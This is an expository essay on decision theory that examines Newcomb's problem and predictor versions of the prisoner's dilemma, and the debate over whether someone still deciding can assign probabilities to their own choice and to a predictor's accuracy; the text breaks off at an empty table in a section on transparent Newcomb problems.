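# Assigning Probabilities to One's Own Predictability in Games Against a Predictor

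## The predictor problem and the probability it asks for

Decision theory is the study of how you should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The uncertainty is usually about something like the weather or the roll of a die, which is unrelated to what anyone expected you to do. In a small family of problems, it is about a predictor, an agent that forecasts your choice and acts on the forecast. Your payoff then depends on whether the forecast matches your choice, and some rules for choosing require you to assign a probability to that match. Philosophers, statisticians and game theorists disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can have such a probability, what it should be, and how much cooperation it can support.

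### Two games against a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. In the usual version, you face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all this, but you don't know what it forecast, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

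| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument favors taking one box because people who do so nearly always find the million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The dominance argument favors taking both, since that pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. When Martin Gardner described the puzzle in *Scientific American*, hundreds of readers wrote in. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's count of the first 148 letters. Of these, 89 favored one box, 37 favored both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

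The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who cannot communicate, each of whom either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* ranks a player's outcomes from best to worst as defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. Defection therefore dominates, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In the one-shot game the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

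*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the prisoners Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the predictor's forecast. You cannot influence it, but if the two of you think alike, your own choice is some evidence of it. On Lewis's account, the other prisoner need not form any opinion about you, because a person in the same predicament is a rough replica of you whose choice could serve as a prediction of yours.

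In the version that matters most here, the other player is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates if and only if it predicts that you will cooperate. With Lewis's sums, your payoffs against such a player are those in the table above, with cooperating in place of one-boxing. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, exclude the prisoner's dilemma from their class of prediction games because the predictor would do better to defect whatever it forecast, and so has no use for a forecast. A conditional cooperator gives up $1,000 every time it cooperates, so anyone who puts one into the game has to stipulate that it follows its rule anyway.

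### Credence and the two decision theories

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A conditional credence is your credence in one thing on the supposition of another. The standard definition of the probability of S given A is the probability that S and A are both true, divided by the probability of A. This ratio is undefined if the probability of A is zero.

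A case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows why decision theory uses conditional credences. A student reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she passes or fails, so not studying dominates. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. She values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2. Weighting each value by its conditional credence gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

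Evidential decision theory applies that calculation to every decision. It ranks acts by their expected payoff given that you perform them, where an expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the payoff they are expected to cause, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The two rules rank the student's options the same way, because studying helps to cause a pass. Their rankings can differ when an act is evidence of something good without helping to bring it about.

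Nozick's own example of the gap, which he repeats in Gardner's column, is a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease whose gene also produces a scholarly inclination. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career cannot change who his father was. Defenders of evidential decision theory answer such cases with what the textbook chapter calls the "tickle defence". They argue that the man can already feel his scholarly inclination, and once he has taken it into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about his genes. Whether this defence applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what you know about yourself and about the predictor's method.

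### The break-even accuracy

Write r for your credence of being predicted, given an act: your own probability that the forecast matches your choice, on the supposition that you make that choice. Assume for now that r is the same for both choices, and that a dollar is worth the same to you whether it is your first or your millionth. If you take one box, you get the million when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong:

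one-boxing = r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r

If you take both, a correct forecast leaves you with $1,000 and a mistaken one with $1,001,000:

two-boxing = r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r)

The two are equal when 2,000,000r = 1,001,000, so the break-even accuracy is r = 0.5005. Above this accuracy, evidential decision theory favours taking only one box.

This threshold is barely better than a coin toss. It is low because the million is much larger than the thousand; if the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, the break-even accuracy would be 0.55. At r = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, and even at r = 0.6 it is $600,000 and $401,000. Nozick nonetheless presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks he was wrong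 and that many people would still take one. If people still disagree at modest values of r, the dispute does not need a predictor with fantastic powers, and ordinary people guessing one another's choices may be accurate enough to raise it.

The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook chapter's version, the prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do whatever you do, your expected sentence is 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 years if you confess, so evidential decision theory favours silence. The break-even accuracy in this game depends on the payoffs.

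### Why causal decision theory takes both boxes

For the causal calculation you need your credence that the million is in the box, full stop, with no supposition about what you will do. Call it q. Your choice cannot affect the contents, so the same q goes into both lines:

one-boxing = 1,000,000q

two-boxing = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever q is, and r does not appear in the comparison. A better predictor may change your view of what is in the box, but it changes both lines by the same amount. Lewis accepted that you should take the thousand however reliable the process is, and that you should defect against your fellow prisoner even if you are certain that the two of you will decide alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the same verdict for a predictor that is certain to be right, on the ground that a one-boxer who finds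 the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

To see the force of this, imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will tell you to take both boxes whether it is empty or full. You already know her advice, so it is hard to see why you should wait for it, or why she needs to exist.

One-boxers answer that the people who follow this advice mostly get $1,000. Two-boxers agree, but say that those people faced an empty box and got as much as they could. Both sides have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the evidence your choice provides should count when you make it. Only someone who thinks it should count has to settle on a value for r.

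### Three quantities that go by one name

The claim that a predictor is right 90 percent of the time could describe its accuracy over past players, your credence that it predicted you correctly given each act, or your overall credence that its forecast is right. These numbers can be very different.

A predictor's accuracy is the share of its past forecasts that proved right, and it needs to be stated separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. If 900 of 1,000 past players took both boxes and the predictor forecast two-boxing every time, its forecasts were right for 90 percent of players but wrong for every one-boxer. No one who took one box found a million, so this record gives even an evidential decision theorist no reason to one-box.

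Lewis's formula covers cases where the predictor is more reliable for one choice than for the other. He averages your credence that the forecast is right given that you take the thousand and your credence that it is right given that you decline it. Evidential decision theory favours declining only if this average exceeds 0.5005. For the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, the credences are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5, which is slightly too low.

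"Right 90 percent of the time" may mean that 90 percent of the people forecast to one-box did so, but the evidential calculation requires the share of one-boxers whom the predictor forecast to one-box. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out this subtler problem, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) report in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. An invented record of a thousand players shows how much the two shares can differ.

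| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Took both boxes | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Forecasts of one-boxing and forecasts of two-boxing were each correct 90% of the time. But only half of the one-boxers found the million, so one-boxing paid $500,000 on average, not $900,000.

Your credence r should reflect everything you know that bears on your own case, including how the predictor works, what sort of person you are and how your deliberation is going. The predictor's record, even when broken down correctly, covers other people. An economist wrote to Gardner to complain that one-boxers compute the average payoff of people who choose one box, when the question is what a given individual will get. Neal turns this complaint into a condition on the problem. You can use the record to set r only if nothing else you know should change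 your probability that the forecast is right, given your choice.

The remaining quantity is your overall credence that the forecast is right, before you suppose anything about your choice. To calculate it, you need an act credence x, which is your probability, while still deciding, that you will take one box. The overall credence is x times r for one-boxing, plus (1 − x) times r for two-boxing. If r is the same for both acts, x drops out and the overall credence equals r, which is probably why people so seldom distinguish the two.

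An example of Neal's shows that r can be far from both the predictor's accuracy and your overall credence that its forecast is right, even when those two agree. Suppose every player uses a randomising device whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Half of them set it to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Its accuracy is 0.8 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Now suppose you know you are in the first group. Your overall credence that the forecast is right is also 0.8. But you can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so your credence that it is right is 1 given that you take one box and 0 given that you take both. The million is certainly there, and both decision theories recommend taking the extra thousand. Using 0.8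 as r in the evidential formula would instead give $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two, and so recommend taking one box.

This error is easy to make when the table is drawn carelessly. Schmidtz and Wright show that one can label the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken" instead of using the two forecasts. These labels hide the dominance and can lead one to give each column a single probability, which is safe only when r is the same for both acts.

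Evidential decision theory uses r, one value for each act. Causal decision theory uses q, your credence about which forecast the predictor made. If r is the same for both acts, q equals rx + (1 − r)(1 − x). If r is 0.9 and x is 0.1, q is 0.18, and the causal values are $180,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem q cancels when the two acts are compared, but in games without a dominant option it can determine which act causal decision theory recommends. Neither theory uses the predictor's record directly, or the overall credence that the forecast is right.

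It is disputed whether you can hold a credence like r while you are still deciding. The ratio that defines r has your credence in your own act in the denominator, and some philosophers deny that a deliberating person has such a credence. If you can hold one, you still have to work out what it should be, given a record compiled from other people and a good deal of private knowledge about yourself. For an evidential decision theorist, a value above break-even is enough to justify cooperating, but for a causal decision theorist, even a value of 1 gives no reason to cooperate as long as your choice does not influence the forecast.

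## Philosophical arguments: can you hold a credence about a choice you are still making?

Suppose you have not yet decided whether to take one or both of Newcomb's boxes. A friend may think there is a 70 percent chance that you will take only one. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that you are in no position to assign such a probability yourself. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that while you are deciding what to do, you should not also estimate how likely you are to do it. If he is right, the person choosing has no act credence x, which also puts the ratio that defines r in doubt.

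This thesis concerns what you can believe about your own choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separates it from the question of whether anyone with full information about a free agent could always predict what the agent will do. Others might be able to predict your choice perfectly even if you should not predict it yourself.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that it does. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not assign a credence of 0 or 1 to any of the options. This version has had many defenders and is easy to believe, since someone who is already certain of taking both boxes seems to have nothing left to decide. On the strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, the person choosing assigns no credences to the options at all.

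Levi (2007), replying to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks that even the weak thesis should be weakened. A fair coin tossed forever could fail to come up heads half the time in the long run, although the probability of this is 0. Since an event with probability 0 can still be possible, Levi's version requires only that you regard each option as a serious possibility. The difference matters little for a single choice involving two boxes.

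Levi applies both theses only to the choice you are making now. He thinks you can predict tomorrow's choices just as you predict other people's. This exemption makes planning possible, but it becomes awkward when the time to choose arrives. Suppose that yesterday you had good evidence for a 70 percent chance that you would take one box today. You still have the evidence and remember how you reached the figure, but on the strong thesis you no longer have that credence. Rabinowicz suggests on Levi's behalf that the part of the mind that forms beliefs might keep the credence while the part that chooses has no access to it. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we would often find that we already had an opinion. It would be strange to say that the question had created that opinion.

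### Bets on your own choice

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on an old way of measuring belief. If a ticket pays $200 when it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90, their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. On the betting interpretation of probability, that rate is their credence in rain.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails when the ticket is on your own choice, because you will then look only at how much you stand to gain. In an example based on Rabinowicz's reconstruction, you would rather stay in than go out, and the difference is worth $4 to you. Someone offers you a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if you go out. You would clear $5, so you buy the ticket and go. If the ticket had cost $4 and paid $6, the ratio of price to prize would have been the same, but you would have cleared only $2 and turned it down. Your willingness to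 bet doesn't follow any ratio of price to prize, so you have no betting rate for going out and, if credences are betting rates, no credence that you will.

As Rabinowicz points out, this works only if you are certain that you will go out once you have the ticket. You can buy the ticket without deciding to go, and if you suspect that you will stay home, you may reasonably pass up the $5. You could be certain of going only if you were certain of acting rationally, and then you would already know which option you were going to take. The weak thesis rules that out, and Spohn surely did not mean to give up the weak thesis to prove the strong one.

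Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by supposing only that you think you would probably go out if you held the ticket. Being offered the ticket then raises your credence that you will go out. A betting rate is supposed to be a disposition you have whether or not anyone offers you a bet, so it cannot measure a credence that the offer changes. This seems to prove too much, since a bet on what you will do next month would also give you a motive. But we can imagine you forgetting that bet as soon as you make it, whereas you have no time to forget a bet on a choice you are making now.

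Levi treats the choice and the bet as a single decision. Suppose you prefer to take one box, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you do.

1. Your credence in an option is your betting rate for it.
2. You can take one box or both, with or without the ticket, and you will carry out whichever combination you choose.
3. At any price below $100, taking one box with the ticket pays more than taking one box without it, and at $100 it pays the same. Your betting rate for one-boxing is therefore 1, which makes you certain that you will take one box.
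4. Something you are certain not to do is not among your options.
5. Your only options are therefore the ones you rank highest, and a rule of rational choice has nothing to exclude.

Levi insists that such a rule must sometimes exclude something, so he concludes that you should not assign credences to your options.

Rabinowicz denies that being willing to choose the combination of bet and action commits you to accepting the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, you may be happy to buy the ticket and take one box, yet refuse to pay $99 for the ticket if there is some chance that you will change your mind about the box. Levi answers that the set-up leaves no room for this doubt, because choosing a combination means carrying out both halves. On his view, if you are wondering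 what you will do while you price the ticket, you have stopped deliberating and are predicting your own choice instead.

Levi seems right about what a person who is still deciding would pay for a bet on her own choice. But it doesn't follow that this price measures her confidence, and Levi's reply does not really claim that it does. He says his argument was always conditional on equating credences with betting rates, and that someone could coherently have credences about her own options without using them to calculate expected values. Rabinowicz grants that you have no ordinary betting rate for a choice you are making, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates.

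He also describes an unusual bet that would avoid the difficulty. You and another person fix a price for a ticket that pays $100 if you take one box, and you promise to buy or sell it, whichever the other person demands. You have no idea which it will be, so the promise gives you no reason to favour either choice. Suppose x, your credence that you will take one box, is 0.3. Above $30 you risk having to buy at an expected loss, and below $30 you risk having to sell at one. If you judge a gamble by its worst expected payoff, you will accept only at $30. Nobody could use this bet to measure real people's credences, since the slightest hunch about what the other person will demand would give you a reason to favour one choice, and under Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty you would refuse even at $30. But the example does at least define an act credence in terms of betting.

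### What the credence would be for

Spohn's shorter argument is that you choose the act you like best, however probable it is, so its probability doesn't affect the choice and there is no point in saying that you have one. Levi agrees, because he thinks credences are for calculating expected values. He calls act credences "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that a credence can be useless without being harmful. He sees no reason to give it up if you had it before you started to deliberate and have learned nothing that undermines it. It may save you time, since there is little reason to think hard about an unattractive option that you are very unlikely to take. Act credences also help to explain cases in which leaning towards an option makes it look worse, so that you keep changing your mind. Spohn objects, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints in a note, that these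 last two points treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberating, a task for which he thinks it is inadequate.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, made the process of deliberation central in a 2002 paper. Liu and Price (2019) describe his account at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that credences about your own acts play no part in justifying a choice, but he thinks we need them to explain how a choice comes about. On his account, you become more confident that you will decide on an option as it starts to look better, and you have decided once you are certain.

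This looks like wishful thinking, since your confidence rises without any new outside evidence. Joyce, borrowing from the philosopher David Velleman, answers that beliefs about your own decisions are self-fulfilling. Becoming more confident that you will decide to take one box makes it more likely that you will, so the added confidence supplies its own evidence. This would be absurd for ordinary beliefs, because becoming more confident that it will rain does not make rain more likely.

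Liu and Price think that much of this disagreement is about words. They compare Joyce with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. In Ramsey's model, offering you a gamble on your own choice amounts to attaching a prize to that choice. Your response shows what you want, not how likely you think you are to do it, so the strong thesis is true in that model. But it's easy to build a model in which the thesis is false. Suppose your phone estimates how likely you are to do something, based on your messages and restaurant bookings, and we count its figures as yours wherever you have none. You and the phone together then have an act credence. Joyce describes a growing belief about what you will decide, and Ramsey would call the same thing a growing intention. Both accept that you are making it true that you will act a certain way, not finding out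 whether you will.

Joyce also agrees with Liu and Price on a more substantial point, that a deliberating person may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price consider this the sound core of Levi's thesis, however one defines "credence."

### Gaps, and the record of your past behaviour

Hájek (2016) makes the most thorough attack on the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, arguing that credence gaps would undermine the basic rules of probabilistic reasoning. Liu and Price (2019) quote and answer his main objections in *Heart of DARCness*. One is that credences are supposed to change only in response to evidence, by a fixed rule, but on the strong thesis they vanish when you begin to deliberate and reappear when you finish. Another is that the gaps would spread. If you are deciding between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and your wife will worry if and only if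 you go to Iraq, you cannot have a credence about whether she will worry. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may predict your choice while you may not, although you usually know more about it than they do.

Liu and Price answer that gaps in credence are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident at noon that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75 percent confident would now be misleading, and she hasn't yet settled on another figure. The example makes gaps seem less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to produce one. Marple's gap opened because she had learned something, whereas you learn nothing new by starting to deliberate about the boxes.

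Liu and Price need a further argument for that, and they take it from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, if a guest house owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it, you can only treat the second question as a repeat of the first, and you answer both by deciding. This supports the limited claim that you cannot settle what to do by studying yourself as you would study a stranger. You could still hold a credence you formed earlier, and Liu and Price allow that we may still call it a credence.

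In *Deliberation and prediction*, a response to Hájek, Vavova (2016) considers how you should use such a record. One runner, who has kept 30 percent of her exercise resolutions, is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Another is fit enough but has a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would quote the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30 percent as the second should treat his, because sticking to the training is up to her. But the first runner can't ignore the figure either, just as a smoker who disregards how often people fail to quit will probably try to quit in a way that fails. In Vavova's view, deliberation therefore complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

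Vavova sketches two ways of making this precise. The runner might be more than 30 percent confident of success, which breaks the usual rule that your credence should match the known chance. Or the runner might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Vavova doesn't say how large either difference should be, and she applies the point only to things that are hard to do. Picking up one box is about as hard as choosing a wine, so her argument barely applies to Newcomb's problem. It applies better to someone who resolves in advance to cooperate and expects to be tempted not to.

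### From your choice to the forecast

So far the dispute has been about x, but a predictor problem asks how likely the forecast is to match your choice. Write r₁ for the value of r if you take one box, and r₂ for its value if you take both. Your overall credence that the forecast is right is then

r₁x + r₂(1 − x).

When r₁ and r₂ are equal, x cancels. So someone who accepts the strong thesis and sets both to 0.9 can be 90 percent confident that the predictor was right without any view about what she will do.

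If r₁ is 0.92 and r₂ is 0.83, the sum is 0.83 + 0.09x. It is 0.83 if you are sure to take both boxes and 0.92 if you are sure to take one. Naming any figure in between commits you to a value of x, so if you say 0.875, x has to be 0.5. On the strong thesis, you can say only that the sum lies between 0.83 and 0.92. So x cancels only if the predictor is exactly as accurate with one-boxers as with two-boxers, which real predictors rarely are.

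Your credence q that the million is in the box depends on x even when r₁ and r₂ are equal. If both are 0.9, any value you give q commits you to a value of x. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis therefore extends to every event that depends probabilistically on your choice, and he cites Spohn and Levi as accepting this. The result is peculiar in Newcomb's problem because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before you came in. On the strong thesis, anyone else may have a credence about what is inside, but you may not until you have decided.

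The two decision theories are affected very differently. Evidential decision theory needs only r₁ and r₂. With 0.92 and 0.83, one-boxing is worth $920,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.17 × $1,000,000, or $171,000, and neither calculation uses x. One worry is that r₁ is by definition a ratio with x as the denominator. But Ramsey had already written that you can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in the other. If conditional credences are basic in this way, the definition is no obstacle. Rabinowicz asks only that it be possible to fill in the missing credences consistently. On the weak thesis, as he states it, the problem never arises, because x is strictly between 0 and 1 and the ratio is always defined.

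Levi has a more specific complaint about Newcomb's problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability of a choice given the forecast. To turn this into the probability of the forecast given the choice, you need q, and q and the reliability together fix x. He concludes that Newcomb's problem, so described, is not a proper decision problem. The complaint is fair against anyone who derives r this way. It is also a reason not to read "90 percent accurate" in both directions at once. If you are 90 percent confident of each forecast given the matching choice, and of each choice given the matching forecast, x must be 0.5. An evidential decision theorist who denies having an act credence has to obtain r₁ and r₂ directly, for instance from the share of past one-boxers whom the predictor forecast correctly.

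Causal decision theory doesn't need a value for q in Newcomb's problem, where one option dominates, but it does when neither option dominates, and you can't assign q without assigning x. Levi thinks the crowding-out thesis counts against both causal decision theory and Richard Jeffrey's original form of evidential decision theory, which gives every proposition a probability, including acts. But an evidential decision theorist can drop the act probabilities and keep the calculation, which a causal decision theorist can't do when neither option dominates.

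One view in this literature would also undermine r. Liu and Price report that in 1993 Price described free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. The forecast is not an effect of your choice, so on this view the two are independent. Then r₁ is q and r₂ is 1 − q, and their average is exactly 0.5, slightly below the 0.5005 that evidential decision theory requires for one-boxing. Everyone should then take both boxes, however good the predictor's record. Joyce's version is narrower and does not have this consequence. It lets you disregard the evidence about which act you will choose, because your belief about that helps to make itself true. Your confidence that the predictor foresaw your choice cannot affect a forecast that has already been made.

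### Betting on the predictor

Once you have chosen, the trouble with bets disappears. If you have taken one box but not yet opened it, a bet that the forecast was right can no longer influence your choice, and a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it was right is r₁. Before you choose, Levi's argument still applies. If r₁ is 0.92 and r₂ is 0.83, an evidential decision theorist who intends to take one box would pay up to 92 cents for the ticket, which is r₁ and not her overall credence. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9, she would pay up to 90 cents whichever act she intends.

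Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, built a problem out of such a bet in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). His target was the idea that makes two-boxing attractive. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states this idea as the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for a single choice also supports it for a sequence of choices, and that causal decision theorists will violate the sequence version.

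In "Newcomb insurance", as Neal describes it, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 if it was and lose $75 if it wasn't. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 if it was and lose $25 if it wasn't. The bets are fair when r, the probability that the forecast was right, is 0.75.

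| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", whatever the forecast was. Taking one box and betting "wrong" likewise pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". So if you compare whole plans, you should never bet "right". But suppose r is 0.8 and you have already chosen your boxes. Betting "right" now gains $5 on average and betting "wrong" loses $5, so causal and evidential decision theory both tell you to bet "right". A causal decision theorist who takes the steps one at a time will therefore end up with a plan that she knows is $50 worse than another. So will an evidential decision theorist, who takes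 one box and bets "right", which she expects to be worth $85. Ahmed accepts this, since he only wants to show that "you could have done better" is no reason to prefer causal decision theory.

The case also shows that a causal decision theorist needs an act credence, x, to get an answer. If she foresees that she will bet "right", taking one box is worth 200q − 75 and taking both is worth 25, so she takes one box if q is above 0.5. With r the same for both acts, that happens exactly when x is above 0.5, so she does whatever she was already inclined to do. If she instead picks a whole plan and means to stick to it, she compares a certain $75 with 200q − 25, and whichever option she leans towards, the other looks better.

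Neal replies that no realistic predictor could create this problem. Many people who reason causally will keep switching between the two undominated plans as they try to choose. Neal imagines them pressing a button that changes their provisional choice until a hidden timer runs out. Their final choice is effectively random, with x and q both close to 0.5. If the predictor cannot foresee which choice they will hold when the timer runs out, its forecast will be right half the time, and nobody would risk $75 to win $25 by betting that it is right. If it can foresee this with 80 percent accuracy, it must be anticipating every stray thought and movement, such as thinking about dinner or shifting in an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the person could do that, and argues that both theories would then recommend taking one box and betting "right".

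The reply works well against the version in which people choose whole plans. It is weaker against the causal decision theorist who foresees her own later bet, since her choice doesn't keep switching. Neal doubts that her choice would really be stable, because a thoughtful person would notice that it rested on a first impression, but he does not pursue the point. Ahmed might also say that a case can test a principle even if no one could build it. Neal's objection does show that a stated accuracy of 0.8 doesn't always carry over to a new problem. People who know that they will have to bet on the forecast deliberate differently, which may change how predictable they are.

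### What coherence leaves open

Arguments of this kind can show which credences are coherent together. If r₁ is 0.92 and r₂ is 0.83, an overall credence of 0.95 is incoherent whatever you think you will do. An act credence fixes your credence about the contents of the box, and if you refuse to have an act credence, you can't have a credence about the contents either. None of the betting arguments shows that act credences are themselves incoherent, and Levi now says this of his own argument.

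The dispute between Levi and Rabinowicz does not settle the value of r. Values of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally coherent, and every step in the dispute would be the same with either. The same is true of 0.5, at which an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes. To choose among these values, you need to know something about how the predictor works and how closely you resemble the people it has predicted before.

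## Logical arguments: predictions that the chooser can anticipate or upset

Coherence alone allows almost any value of r as long as the chooser doesn't know the forecast. But some choosers can work out the forecast, and anyone who knows it can make it false by choosing differently.

### The chooser who does the opposite

A rival is trying to forecast whether you will take one box or both, and you care more about proving the rival wrong than about the money. If the rival announces a forecast, you do the opposite. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping the forecast secret would not help the rival.

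Scriven calls a chooser contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose such a chooser also has all the predictor's information about her and enough time to work out what it implies.

1. Assume that the information implies that she will take one box, and that she really will.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that the predictor forecasts one-boxing.
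3. She wants to upset the forecast, so she takes both boxes.
4. This contradicts the assumption that she will take one box. The same thing happens if the information implies that she will take both.

The predictor's information therefore either contains an error or implies nothing about her choice. Reversing the forecast to allow for her contrariness doesn't help. As Lewis and Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), she will work out the predictor's final forecast, however many times it reverses. Forecasting only her long-run habits doesn't help either. Scriven notes that if the predictor concludes she takes one box 70 percent of the time, she can take one box 30 percent of the time instead.

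Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer a possible objection that if we really knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the forecast that an all-knowing predictor would have made. After ten rounds, Scriven has upset every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly upset at least one that did.

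Lewis and Richardson accept that such a person can falsify any forecast she manages to work out, but they object that Scriven's argument needs both her and the predictor to have time to finish their calculations. To forecast her choice, the predictor has to follow her calculations, which include her attempt to follow the predictor's. The more calculation either does, the more the other needs to do. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if she runs out of time, she never works out the forecast and can't upset it.

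Suppose, for illustration, that each side can finish its calculation only if it has at least an hour more than the other. A predictor with twelve hours can forecast a chooser with eleven, and a chooser with thirteen can evade that predictor, but no pair of times lets both finish. This is easy to miss because "each can do enough calculation" is true if we fix one side's time and give the other as much as it needs. Scriven's argument requires that both can finish at once, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that.

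Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser with no time limit, who waits until she has the forecast. The predictor could then have unlimited time too. Unless both could finish, neither would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This reply seems right, but it does not refute a weaker result, which they accept. For any given predictor, there could be a chooser whom it cannot predict. Whether you are that chooser depends on how much you know, how fast you think, and what you want. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a one-boxer hopes the predictor is right, and only someone who takes both boxes gains from a mistake.

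### No predictor for every possible agent

The same construction limits even mediocre predictors. No computer program can take a full description of any agent and forecast its choice with at least 65 percent accuracy for every agent. That accuracy is well above break-even at the usual sums, and it may seem that a good psychologist could reach it with anybody. But if such a program existed, an agent could run it on a description of itself and then take the other option, and the program would always be wrong about that agent.

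An agent can also upset a program that randomizes its forecasts. If the program forecasts one-boxing with probability p, the agent can calculate p, then take both boxes if p is at least 0.5 and one box otherwise. The forecast is then right with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is at most 0.5. So no predictor can do better than a coin toss against every possible agent, provided that each agent has time to run the predictor's program.

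A predictor can still be right about 65 percent of its players. If a tenth of them were contrarians of this kind and it was wrong about all of them, it would need to be right about 72 percent of the rest. Reaching 65 percent would be impossible only if contrarians made up more than 35 percent of the players. So a report that a predictor is 65 percent accurate is logically possible, but you can ask whether its record includes people who reason as you do.

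### Boxes you can see into

Upsetting a forecast takes no computing power if you can see the forecast. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a version in which you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Suppose the predictor puts it there if and only if it forecasts that you will end up taking one box. Your choice can depend on what you see, so you have four policies.

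| If the million is there | If it is missing | Which forecast would be right? |
|---|---|---|
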